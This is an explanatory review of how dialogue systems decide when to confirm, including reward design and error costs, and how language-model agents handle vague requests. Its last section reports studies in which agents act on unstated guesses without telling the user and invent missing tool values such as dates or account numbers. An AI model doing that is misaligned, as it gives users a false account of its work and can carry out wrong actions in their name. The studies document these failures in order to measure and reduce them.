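The first factor reflects which kinds of reply usually follow which kinds of question, such as "yes" after a confirmation. The second is high if the reply fits the goal and low if it doesn't. After "You want Chinese food?", a "yes" fits only goals that include Chinese food, and a "no" fits only the others. A reply such as "I want Indian" raises the probability of goals with Indian food, whether or not the caller also says "no".

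In 3,000 simulated dialogues at each error rate, this model of the user greatly raised the success rate, and nearly all of the gain came from the second factor. Keizer and colleagues then applied the model to 4,231 turns from trials with real people. Reweighting the possible interpretations of each reply raised the accuracy of the most probable one from 72.9% to 73.2%. The recognizer and the component that interpreted its output supplied an average of only 1.4 interpretations per reply, and always choosing the best one would have raised accuracy to just 77.2%. Knowing what was asked helps a system choose the right interpretation only when that interpretation is among the candidates, as it usually was in the simulations.

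### When there is nothing to check

Explicit and implicit confirmation both need a guess to check. Sometimes the recognizer returns nothing usable, or a result that scores so low that the system rejects it, and the system must then ask again or do something else. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, compared ten ways to respond to such failures, using RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Forty-six people made 449 calls. For half of them, RoomLine picked one of the ten at random each time it failed to understand. The next table shows how often it correctly understood the caller's next turn after each response.

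| What the system did | Understood the next turn |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Gave full help: progress so far, the question and sample answers | 58.5% |
| Gave sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeated its question | 49.2% |
| Explained the question and gave sample answers | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeated its question in more detail | 37.7% |
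| Said only that it had not understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

The top three did not differ significantly, and the next three did significantly better than the last four. Each figure comes from 46 to 90 attempts, so the exact order means little. For example, the middle-length help message scored lower than both the shorter and the longer one.

Moving on worked best, but the comparison favors it in two ways. The measure counts any correctly understood answer as a success, even if the system has given up on the original question. RoomLine could also move on only where it had another way to reach the same goal. For instance, if it could not understand a caller's answer about room size, it could start suggesting rooms one at a time. Still, the result agrees with Skantze's earlier experiment in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, in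 which people played the part of a dialogue system while a real speech recognizer garbled what callers said. The people playing the system tended to ask another question about the task, to test their idea of what the caller was trying to do, rather than say they had not understood.

Asking the caller to repeat ranked near the bottom because it helps mainly when noise has obscured the answer. About 62% of RoomLine's failures to understand came from the speech recognizer. In most of the rest, the caller had said something the system was not built to handle. For example, it understood "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase reservation". A caller who repeats "erase reservation" more clearly will fail again, while one who hears a sample answer may switch to words the system understands.

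Callers don't always do what the system asks. When RoomLine asked them to repeat themselves, only 31% did. Across all ten methods, callers rephrased about 45% of the time and repeated about 20% of the time. The system understood rephrased and repeated answers about equally often, but it understood more, 63%, when callers changed the content of their answer.

For the other half of the participants, a human "wizard", Bohus, listened to the call and had one or two seconds to choose among the same ten methods. He most often asked the caller to repeat, which worked 53.0% of the time, up from 33.7%, presumably because he did so when he could hear that noise was the problem.

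The effect on whole calls depended on whether the caller was a native speaker of English. Native speakers completed 85.2% of their tasks with both the wizard and random choices. Non-native speakers completed 57.4% with the wizard and 31.6% with random choices. The recognizer got twice as many of their words wrong, so they spent much more of the call on recovery. User satisfaction did not differ significantly for either group.

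The wizard's results show that better choices exist, but a running system can't listen to the call as he could. Bohus and Rudnicky therefore had a program estimate each method's chance of success from information available during a call, such as the number of words in the failed utterance, the noise level and the number of failures so far. For five of the ten methods, the estimates beat always predicting the more common outcome. When the wizard had happened to choose the method with the highest estimate, the system understood the next turn 69.8% of the time, compared with 46.6% for all his choices except moving on, which the learned policy could not use. Bohus and Rudnicky warn that the cases in which he chose that method may simply have been the easy ones.

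### Why the same question can fail twice

The Hidden Information State system's belief update, like the one in the ticket problem, treats recognition errors as independent from one turn to the next, but real recognizers do worse after a mistake. In a 1998 study by Levow that Krahmer and colleagues cite, the recognizer got 16% of utterances wrong after getting the previous one right, and 44% after getting it wrong. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous utterance was recognized correctly, the overall error rate would be about 22%. A model that applied 22% to every utterance would predict two errors in a row about 5% of the time and three in a row about 1% of the time, but the actual rates would be about 10% and 4%.

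Krahmer and colleagues suspect over-articulation, but the mix of callers may also explain some of the increase. RoomLine's recognizer got 20% of words wrong for native speakers and 40% for non-native speakers, so an error also suggests that the caller is someone it often misrecognizes. The next utterance would then be more likely to fail even if the caller spoke in the same way.

Getting the same wrong word again, like the Communicator's "Hilton" for "Hamilton", is a more serious problem than a higher error rate with varied errors. In an invented example, a caller is equally likely to be leaving from either place, and the recognizer returns "Hilton" for 90% of Hilton callers and 20% of Hamilton callers. One "Hilton" result raises the probability of Hilton to 0.82. If the system re-asks, gets "Hilton" again and treats it as independent evidence, the probability rises to 0.95.

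But suppose that whatever made a Hamilton caller sound like "Hilton" the first time, such as an accent or a gap in the vocabulary, does so again 80% of the time, and that the recognizer repeats a correct "Hilton" 95% of the time. These likelihoods are so close that the second "Hilton" should raise the probability only from 0.82 to 0.84. The system has used a turn to gain almost no information, and it may issue the wrong ticket because its estimate is 95%.

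An explicit check avoids this problem, because a recognizer that confuses "Hamilton" with "Hilton" can still tell "yes" from "no". If it gets those two words right 95% of the time, and the caller answers with one of them, a "yes" to "Are you leaving from Hilton?" raises the probability of Hilton from 0.82 to 0.99, and a "no" lowers it to 0.19. Asking for the city again would also take one turn, but the system would learn far less from the answer.

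If the caller answers "no", the system still needs the right city, and asking in the same way may produce "Hilton" again. The system can instead rule out that answer, ask the caller to spell the name, or ask for the province first. A POMDP could learn to do this if its hidden state included the last recognition result and its model made repeating an error more likely than making a new one. The state would be larger, and the designers would need recordings of callers answering the same question twice to estimate how often errors repeat.

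## Who sets the cost of a question and the cost of a mistake?

Whether a system should use a turn to check "Hilton" depends on how bad a wrong ticket is. In almost every system that researchers have trained, a designer set the penalty for that mistake. A learned policy is optimal only for the rewards its designer supplied. If those rewards do not match what callers care about, more training will not reveal the error, because training scores every policy by the same rewards.

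### How far one number moves the policy

In the voicemail problem, each question carried a penalty of 1. Suppose the penalty is $c$ instead, and the system may ask at most twice. It starts 65% sure that the caller wants to save the message. If it asks at all, its best plan is still to ask a second time only after "delete". A caller's answers can take three paths:

| Answers | Chance, caller wants to save | Chance, caller wants to delete | Act | Contribution to expected reward |
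|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Save" | 0.52 | 0.105 | Save | 0.52 × 5 − 0.105 × 10 = 1.55 |
| "Delete", "save" | 0.104 | 0.0735 | Save | 0.104 × 5 − 0.0735 × 10 = −0.215 |
| "Delete", "delete" | 0.026 | 0.1715 | Delete | 0.1715 × 5 − 0.026 × 20 = 0.3375 |

The contributions add up to 1.6725. The system always asks the first question and asks the second 37.5% of the time, so it asks 1.375 questions on average. Saving at once is worth −0.25, so asking is better when

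$$1.6725 - 1.375c > -0.25, \quad\text{that is, when } c < 1.398$$

With a penalty of 1.3 per question, the system asks every caller questions. At 1.5 it asks none, and because it starts with a 65% probability that the caller wants to keep each message, it never deletes anything. Removing the limit on the number of questions raises the break-even penalty only to about 1.5.

The other rewards matter as much. With the penalty for a question back at 1, the system also stops asking if the penalty for a wrong save falls from 10 to below about 6.8, or if the penalty for a wrong delete rises from 20 to above about 41. Asking is useful here only because the answers might lead the system to delete, and when the penalty for a wrong delete is that high, two answers of "delete" are not strong enough evidence to justify deleting. Raising the penalty for a mistake can therefore make a system ask less, at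 least when it can ask only twice.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so the designer is choosing only the ratios between them. For a caller who wants the message deleted, the right act earns 5 and the wrong one loses 10, a gap of 15. A penalty of 1 per question therefore implies that this caller would answer up to 15 questions to avoid the mistake, and a penalty of 1.4 implies about 11. No callers were asked which figure was closer. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a mistake was worth 20 questions in Williams and Young's ticket problem and about 200 for the robot Flo. NJFun had no penalty for questions, so its rewards set no limit on how many were worth asking to avoid a mistake.

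For *Practical dialogue manager development using POMDPs*, Bui, van Schooten and Hofs built simplified POMDP models for three applications: a telephone service that answers factual questions, a route finder for rescue workers in a tunnel, and a virtual guide to a music centre. They found the policies very sensitive to small changes in the rewards, particularly to the relative sizes of different kinds of reward, and had to experiment with different values.

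The telephone service of Bui and colleagues penalized questions only indirectly. The system earned 1 for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for a question. But the simulated caller hung up on any turn with a probability of 0.1, so each question risked ending the call before the system could answer. They set that probability by hand, but a company could measure it from its own call records, which is much easier than measuring annoyance. The first policy also tended to confirm a random guess before the caller had said anything, because it was penalized for neither confirming nor asking an open question. Bui and colleagues suggest fixing this by giving the open question a reward slightly above zero.

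### Where the guesswork went

Designers usually attach a small penalty to each turn and a large reward or penalty to the end of the call, and they almost always choose the sizes by intuition. Reinforcement learning was supposed to take the "art" out of dialogue design, but in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek (2006), of Microsoft Research, calls the reward function perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method. He objects that designers who adjust rewards until the system stops doing something odd are still writing the policy by hand, only less directly.

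Paek's second complaint is that learned policies are hard to repair. If a customer reports that the system did something baffling several turns into a call, a developer working with a flowchart can find the box and change it. In a learned policy, changing that one action may mean changing the rewards, the state description, the transition probabilities or the discount factor, and any of these can alter what the system does elsewhere. He thinks some developers would be better off writing rules they understand than adjusting rewards they don't understand. In *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, Paek and Pieraccini consider the same issue from industry's side, asking how much these methods can help people who have to deploy commercial systems.

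He also points out that a fixed reward assumes a fixed kind of caller. Someone booking a ticket wants a short call, while someone comparing holiday prices may be happy to talk longer. The system could start by penalizing turns and relax the penalty once it is clear the caller is browsing, but this makes the state larger.

The objection is correct that the guess has moved, but guessing a penalty instead of a threshold makes more difference than Paek allows. A threshold of 0.75 holds for one recognizer and one question, whereas the penalty for a wrong delete stays the same if the telephone line gets noisier, and the system can use it to recompute its thresholds. Paek himself counts an explicit objective as a strength for comparing systems.

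That comparison can be unfair, though, because researchers commonly score a learned policy and a hand-written one by the same rewards when only the learned policy had a chance to adapt to them. Paek argues that a hand-set confidence threshold should first be tuned to the reward too. Williams and Young's flowchart that confirmed every city did much worse than the learned policy when the penalty for a wrong ticket equaled that for 20 questions, but the flowchart did not take this penalty into account. Bui and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their telephone service by tuning the hand-written rule to each noise level. They also found that they could significantly improve their hand-written policies by copying strategies that the POMDP had discovered, such as confirming several times in a row.

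### What errors cost in the Communicator

If the cost of a mistake is a fact about conversations, researchers should be able to measure it. Hirschman and Pao (1993), in *The cost of errors in a spoken language system*, studied how quickly users try to correct misunderstandings and how much those misunderstandings hindered problem solving. *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001) assigned a separate cost to each type of error, aiming to set the confidence threshold from data. Bohus and Rudnicky gave the full analysis in 2002.

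They used 134 calls containing 2,561 utterances. The system's confidence check had accepted or rejected each utterance, and a person had transcribed it, so they could count how often the check was wrong. They measured each call's efficiency as the number of details the system got right minus the number it got wrong, per turn. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a call's efficiency from how often each type of error occurred in it, and the weight on each type of error is its estimated cost.

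Their first estimates surprised them. A false acceptance cost 1.46 and a false rejection 1.44, although everyone expected accepting a wrong result to be worse. They realized that they had mixed two things together. When the Communicator accepts a garbled utterance that contains nothing it can use, it ends up telling the caller that it did not understand, much as if it had rejected the utterance. Only a garbled utterance with a usable detail, such as the wrong city, sends the call off course. Separating the two gave these costs:

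| What happened | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong result that contained a usable detail | 2.12 |
| Rejected a right result | 1.33 |
| Rejected a wrong result | 0.56 |
| Accepted a wrong result with nothing usable in it | 0.48 |

The formula accounted for 94% of the variation in efficiency between calls. By this formula, a harmful false acceptance is 1.6 times as costly as a false rejection. When Bohus and Rudnicky randomly split the calls in half, the ratio was 1.2 in one half and 1.8 in the other, so 1.6 is a rough estimate.

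Much of the difference comes from the definition of efficiency. An accepted right detail counts +1, a rejected one counts 0 and an accepted wrong one counts −1. Compared with getting the detail right, the immediate loss is therefore 1 for a false rejection and 2 for a false acceptance, close to the estimates of 1.33 and 2.12. If a wrong city had counted −5, the same calls would have given a much higher cost for false acceptances. The regression's estimates therefore still depend on the designer's choice of how to define efficiency.

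Bohus and Rudnicky used the four costs to look for the best confidence threshold. The total cost was almost the same at every threshold from 0 to 0.5. They had expected it to be lowest somewhere in the middle, and they call the result counterintuitive. At 0 the system accepts everything, so the Communicator could have switched off its confidence check with hardly any loss of efficiency. In the calls with few recognition errors, accepting everything was the best setting.

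They attribute this mainly to the design of the Communicator. Callers could usually replace a wrong detail by stating the right one, so a false acceptance was easy to undo. When the system rejected an utterance, it only said so and repeated its prompt. They expected the threshold to matter more once the system had better ways to confirm. That explanation is plausible, and it means the costs depend on how one system recovers from errors as much as on its callers.

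The finding also covers only efficiency. A caller who ends up with a flight to Seoul by mistake has lost more than a few details per turn, but an average over the whole call gives a wrong destination the same weight as a wrong time of day. Bohus and Rudnicky also tried to predict whether each call ended with the right information, which is closer to what matters to a caller, but the fit was poor. They had assumed the same cost at every point in a call because 134 calls were too few to estimate a separate cost for each situation.

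### Skantze's price list in syllables

Skantze's *Making grounding decisions* (2007) derives the costs from an analysis of the task and needs data only to estimate a few averages. In linguistics, grounding is how two speakers establish that they have understood each other. Skantze's model also covers confirmations, whereas Bohus and Rudnicky had considered only accepting and rejecting.

The system, HIGGINS, guides pedestrians through a simulated city. It has to infer the user's location from descriptions such as "I can see a red building". It then has the usual four options, which Skantze calls accept, display (an implicit confirmation, such as "Ok, a red building…"), clarify (an explicit one, such as "A red building?") and reject.

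To compare the annoyance of a question with the damage of a mistake, Skantze measured both in syllables, counting those of the user and the system. A longer thesis chapter, also called *Making grounding decisions*, explains why. Among the measures of efficiency in calls by 16 users, the total number of syllables best predicted users' reported satisfaction, accounting for 62% of the variation. The relationship was logarithmic, so doubling the length of a dialogue lowered satisfaction by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6, whether it grew from 200 to 400 syllables or from 400 to 800. An extra syllable therefore seems to matter less in a long dialogue, but the model gives every syllable the same weight.

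If $p$ is the probability that the system heard correctly, the expected costs are:

| Option | Expected cost in syllables |
|---|---|
| Accept | $(1-p)\,M$ |
| Display (implicit confirmation) | $p\,D_1 + (1-p)(D_0 + f_D M)$ |
| Clarify (explicit confirmation) | $p\,(C_1 + f_C R) + (1-p)\,C_0$ |
| Reject | $p\,R$ |

A misunderstanding adds $M$ syllables to the dialogue, and replacing a correct detail that the system has discarded takes $R$ syllables. An implicit confirmation and any reply to it take $D_1$ syllables when the guess is right and $D_0$ when it is wrong. An explicit confirmation and any reply take $C_1$ and $C_0$ syllables in the same two cases.

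The two failure rates, $f_D$ and $f_C$, reflect what HIGGINS assumes when the user neither agrees nor objects. After an implicit confirmation, it assumes its guess is right unless the user objects, so a wrong guess becomes a misunderstanding if the user lets it pass, which happens with probability $f_D$. After an explicit confirmation, it assumes its guess is wrong unless the user agrees, so it discards a right guess with probability $f_C$ and has to replace it.

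The short confirmation exchanges are easy to count in the recordings. If the system's confirming phrase has $g$ syllables, then $D_1 = g + 0.1$, $D_0 = g + 1.2$, $C_1 = g + 1.4$ and $C_0 = g + 2.1$. The failure rates were $f_D = 0.82$ and $f_C = 0.33$.

$M$ and $R$ depend on how much the detail tells the system. Let $h$ be the share of possible positions that a detail rules out, which the system can look up in its map. On average, a detail took 15.0 syllables to obtain and ruled out 33.6% of the positions. A mailbox rules out 78.2%, and it takes about 3.7 average details to do as much, because $0.664^{3.7}$ is about 0.22. Replacing "mailbox" therefore costs about 3.7 × 15, or 56 syllables. In general,

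$$R = 15.0 \times \frac{\log(1-h)}{\log(1-0.336)} \qquad\qquad M = 97.0 \times h$$

The 97.0 in the second formula is the average number of syllables it takes to locate a user from scratch. Skantze multiplies it by $h$ because a misheard detail does harm only if it rules out the user's actual location, and a user whose words were misheard as "mailbox" may still be near one.

Skantze plots the four costs against $p$ and shows which is lowest at each point. His formulas and averages give these thresholds for three utterances:

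| The user says | $M$ | $R$ | Reject | Clarify | Display | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 | 56 | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 | 4.6 | below 0.71 | never | never | above 0.71 |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 | 15 | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | never | above 0.96 |

In the last row the user names a destination, so the formulas for positions don't apply. A mistake there can send the user to the wrong place, and Skantze takes $M$ from how long users continued before they arrived or restated the goal. He sets $R$ to the average of 15.0.

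Suppose the system is 70% sure in each case. It should check the mailbox, because the detail is valuable and a mistake is serious, and the cash machine, because a mistake is ruinous. It should drop the two-storey building, though by a narrow margin, because that detail rules out only 12% of positions and asking about it takes nearly as many syllables as finding out something else. A single set of thresholds for the whole system would treat all three alike and so get at least one of them wrong.

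Implicit confirmation hardly appears in the table because users let an estimated 82% of wrong guesses pass, which makes stating a guess almost as dangerous as accepting it silently. Krahmer and colleagues' train-timetable calls provide no estimate of this share of unnoticed errors. If users had let only 20% pass, implicit confirmation would be the lowest-cost option for the mailbox from 0.42 to 0.96.

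Hirschman and Pao found that users detected the system's misunderstandings in over 85% of cases, so 0.82 is unlikely to hold for spoken systems in general. Skantze suggests that the phrasing was partly at fault. HIGGINS confirmed with fragments such as "Red?", without elaborate control of intonation, and users often did not recognize their purpose. In the thesis chapter he proposes using the model to compare these fragments with full sentences such as "did you say red?", which take more syllables but might fail less often.

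The numbers also depend on the thresholds Skantze had set by hand when he recorded the dialogues. The new thresholds would lead to different conversations and different averages, so he recommends re-estimating the costs repeatedly. He did not test whether the new thresholds work better than hand-set ones. The model also treats each detail separately, does not plan ahead, and assigns a third clarification the same cost as the first, though the report on his own users' frustration gives reason to doubt that the costs are equal.

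### Letting users set the price

Skantze still decided that syllables were what mattered. The alternative is to infer the rewards from users. ELVIS, Walker's system for listening to email, was an early example. Its reward came from PARADISE, a method that fits a regression to users' satisfaction ratings to determine how much weight to give measurable factors, such as whether the call achieved its purpose. Using the resulting formula, ELVIS learned a working policy with real callers, but it could not choose whether to confirm, so the reward did not need to reflect what a confirmation was worth.

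Ratings were also unreliable elsewhere. Bohus and Rudnicky tried satisfaction as their measure for the Communicator, but had ratings from only 35 calls. Their formula accounted for 61% of the variation, compared with 94% for efficiency, and they concluded that ratings were inconsistent from one user to the next. NJFun's callers succeeded more often with the learned policy but did not rate it higher, so training on those ratings would have given the researchers little evidence that the policy was better. Each call also produces only one rating, and the learning method has to determine which of a dozen turns led to it.

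Another approach infers the costs from what people do instead of from ratings. Paek suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would make observed behaviour optimal. In the voicemail problem, for example, an operator could face the same choices, error rates and penalties for wrong acts, and be allowed to ask at most twice. If the operator asks when 65% sure that the caller wants to save, a question must cost less than 1.4. If the operator saves without asking when 75% sure, a question must cost more than 0.82. Observing more choices at beliefs in between would narrow this range further.

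That inference requires knowing everything except the cost being inferred. If the penalties are also unknown, many sets of rewards fit the same behaviour, including the useless one in which every reward is zero, so every choice is equally good. The inference also assumes that the operator chooses optimally.

By the early 2010s this had not replaced the designer's judgement. El Asri (2012) wrote that there was still no general framework for defining the reward function, and that designers usually relied on their experience and intuition. A year later, Young and colleagues described inferring users' rewards from conversations between people, but as a possible way to build better user simulators.

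Conversations between people are also a poor source for estimating the penalty for a confirmation. A human operator understands most callers the first time and has little reason to check. If the inference assumes that the operator mishears as often as the speech recognizer does, it will attribute the operator's few confirmations to a high penalty, and a system trained with that penalty will confirm too little.

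## What changes when the doubt comes from a vague request to a language-model agent?

A language-model agent here is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching the web or sending email. It seldom has to check what a user typed, just as a human operator seldom has to check what a caller said, but the request may still leave out something the agent needs. For example, "List top customers" doesn't say whether "top" means by revenue or by number of orders.

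*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information missing from vague requests into four kinds, based on how agents failed at 33 office tasks. A request can lack a goal ("Write the summary", with no reader or length), a constraint ("Book a reasonable flight", with no budget), an input ("Use the latest dataset", with no location) or context ("Send the report to the team", with no team named).

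### From misheard words to missing ones

In the belief update for a telephone system, most of the doubt came from the recognizer's term, $P(o' \mid u')$. With typed text, that term is close to 1 for the right words and 0 for all others, so the doubt comes instead from $P(u' \mid g',h,a)$, the probability that a user with a given goal would write these words. A user who wants customers ranked by revenue and one who wants them ranked by orders may both type "List top customers", so the system can read the words perfectly and still not know which ranking the user wants.

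Asking the user to repeat the request is therefore useless, since they would give the same sentence again. A useful question has to name the missing detail, so the agent must first notice that something is missing. The agent can still confirm explicitly ("By revenue?") or implicitly ("Here are your top customers by revenue"). *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, similarly sorts responses by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. In the last case, the agent acts on a guess without saying so, much as the Communicator did with Athens.

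A telephone system also had a list of possible goals. The ticket problem had six, and even a national flight service has a finite number of routes. Nobody can list everything a person might mean by "Write the summary", so an agent has no complete set of goals to assign probabilities to.

Pu and colleagues tested which gaps matter by removing details from complete requests and running agents on each shortened version several times, rather than by judging the wording. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agents always filled it correctly. Of 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and only 15 were benign. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks, as happens when "find users aged 18 to 34" loses its age range. Everyday gaps are probably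 less harmful than the ones tested, because the researchers favoured details that a language model had rated as essential and hard to guess.

Their rating multiplies how critical a detail is by one minus how guessable it is. This is a rough version of the value of information, since a detail scores zero if leaving it out would do no harm or if the agent could work it out.

An agent can also often find a missing detail without asking. Only the caller knew the destination when using the Communicator, but a coding agent with a vague bug report can read the code and try to reproduce the error. Looking for the detail takes computing time but saves the user from answering a question. It fails when only the user knows the detail, or when the user has not decided yet. For example, someone who asks for a summary may not have thought about its length.

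Finally, a telephone system usually acted on a request only once, at the end of the call. Pu and colleagues consider agents whose work takes dozens to hundreds of steps, from harmless ones like opening a file to irreversible ones like sending an email. They write that a question during such work breaks the user's concentration and stops the work until the user replies, and that too many questions erode the user's trust. Waiting for a reply is hardly a problem on the telephone, where the caller is always there to answer.

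### Two doubts in one number

A speech recognizer's score estimated one thing, the chance that it had heard correctly, but a language-model agent may report 50% confidence for different reasons. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent. Its confidence may be low because many similar products nearly match a detailed description, in which case it should search more carefully, or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" without giving a colour or size, in which case it should ask.

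Matsnev proposes that the agent report two numbers at every step. The first, request uncertainty, is 0 if the goal has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference on at least one point, and 1 if critical details are missing. The second, action confidence, is the agent's estimate of how likely its chosen action is to move the task forward, given its current understanding of the goal. The agent has to ask if request uncertainty is 0.5 or more. It records request uncertainty before choosing an action, so that the judgement can affect the choice, and it keeps both numbers and their explanations in its history.

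The method consists entirely of prompt instructions. Matsnev considered the alternatives impractical for most people who build on commercial models. Many providers do not expose the probabilities a model assigns to its words, sampling many answers at every step is slow and expensive, and training a separate estimator requires labelled examples.

Matsnev tested agents in a simulated shop and a text-based simulated household. Half the tasks had details removed, such as a product's colour and material, or the object or place in an instruction ("put a mug somewhere"). If the agent asked about one of these tasks, the program revealed the full request. Five models attempted 100 tasks in each setting with each of three methods. The two comparison methods used a single confidence number, and one of them kept that number in the agent's history.

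The F1 score in the next table combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague requests with the share of vague requests it asked about. A perfect score is 1. The figures are averages over the five models.

| | One number, not kept | One number, kept | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: F1 score | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Shop: right choice to ask or not | 32% | 29% | 49% |
| Shop: tasks completed | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
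| Household: F1 score | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Household: right choice to ask or not | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| Household: tasks completed | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |

Separating the two numbers clearly beats both alternatives at deciding when to ask, but its absolute scores are less impressive. Half the requests were vague, so an agent that asked every time would score 0.67, which matches the new method in the household and is much better than it in the shop. In the shop, the method also chose correctly only about half the time, though models differed widely. GLM-4.7 made the right choice there 72% of the time, while GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about a tenth of the vague requests, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were about complete requests.

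Better questions also did not lead to more completed tasks, although agents could ask without penalty and received the full request when they did. On household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate fell from 54% to 23%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on the action, and calls this capability dilution. Across all five sets of tasks in the study, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.8% to 27.0% as the prompts grew. With about 2,500 attempts per method, differences that small could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1's drop from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated copies of real websites is harder to attribute to chance.

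A designer would have to tune the threshold of 0.5 by hand for each model, as designers once did for each recognizer. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked about 62% of vague requests with a threshold of 0.25, 48% with 0.5 and 4% with 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2 did best at 0.75.

Action confidence was no easier to interpret. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every test, with an average gap between stated confidence and actual success of 0.24 to 0.66. Multiplying the confidence from all steps seemed to predict which household tasks would fail, but the number of steps alone predicted failure better, because failed attempts took more steps. Matsnev concludes that prompting can demonstrate the idea of separate uncertainties but that a reliable version would require training.

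### How often agents ask

These agents had explicit instructions to consider asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that coding agents almost never ask without such instructions, even when a request is severely incomplete.

The study used 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. A language model condensed each report into a short summary that left out most of the detail. In one experiment, the agent received either the full report or the summary, along with a prompt that mentioned it could ask questions. The prompts ranged from telling the agent it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success.

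| Model | Mild prompt: vague, did not ask | Mild prompt: complete, asked anyway | Strong prompt: vague, did not ask | Strong prompt: complete, asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

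A stronger prompt mostly made Llama ask about everything. DeepSeek asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and Qwen never asked at all. Only the two Sonnet models could reliably tell a full report from a summary, and Sonnet 3.5 did so best with a medium-strength prompt. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it provides little evidence about newer agents or about questions that arise midway through the work.

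*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on factual questions, some of them ambiguous. Here too, models rarely asked what the user meant, and they almost never refused to answer. Claude models asked the most, but they too asked less often when given background passages. A passage about one of several possible meanings may make that meaning look like the intended one.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes one benchmark in which ten language models asked too few questions, especially as conversations got longer, and another in which agents that lacked a value a tool needed, such as a date or an account number, tended to invent one. Prompting does not reliably solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

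Newer agents can ask too much or too little. When Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user questions, GPT-5.2 overused it and the Gemini models underused it. A benchmark that counts only missed questions would reward GPT-5.2's overuse, just as NJFun's rewards put no limit on confirmations. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that the benchmark HiL-Bench penalizes both kinds of error.

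### What the answers are worth

When agents did ask, the answers helped a great deal. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared three conditions: the full report, the summary alone, and the summary with a prompt that made questions compulsory. A second language model played the user, answering from the full report and saying it didn't know when the report lacked the answer. Every model solved significantly more problems when it asked questions than when it had only the summary, with relative gains of up to 74%. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, the older Claude models up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%.

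The best questions came after some investigation. The Sonnet models read the code first and then asked only for information they could not find there, using about four questions per task. Qwen asked six and got roughly as much information. DeepSeek asked about implementation details that the person who reported the bug was unlikely to know, and Haiku asked every user the same three general questions.

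Asking a question helps an agent less when it can find the answer itself, and does not help if it ignores the answer. Some agents asked which files needed changing, which they could have discovered themselves. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the problems where it got this information and 37.9% of the others. Sonnet 4, which is better at finding its way around code, solved 67.2% and 60.8%. Qwen did slightly worse with the information (52.4% against 55.4%) because it searched the code again after the user had told it where to look. The models decided when to ask, so the problems with and without this information may differ in difficulty.

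Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured information by how far the user's answers moved the text's numerical representation away from the summary's. They acknowledge that this measure weighs all information equally. Howard's objection to Shannon's measure therefore applies here, since a detail counts the same whether or not it changes the fix.

Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from 100 tasks in which agents use tools from several online services. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

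| Model | Full request | One detail missing, cannot ask | One missing, can ask | Two missing, cannot ask | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

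The first column overstates the models' performance, because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each already solved at least once. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so part of the drop from 100 would probably have occurred even with the full request.

The gain from asking avoids that problem because both conditions use the same shortened requests. It was larger for all five models when two details were missing than when one was, though only barely for Sonnet 4.5. The other four models also completed a larger share of the tasks with two missing details. Pu and colleagues suggest that this is because the user had more to tell. Larger gaps may also be easier to notice. Pu and colleagues report that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could hurt agents' performance more than deleting it, because the phrase led them to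 confidently assume a particular file. The figures are consistent with 38 tasks missing one detail and 62 missing two, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

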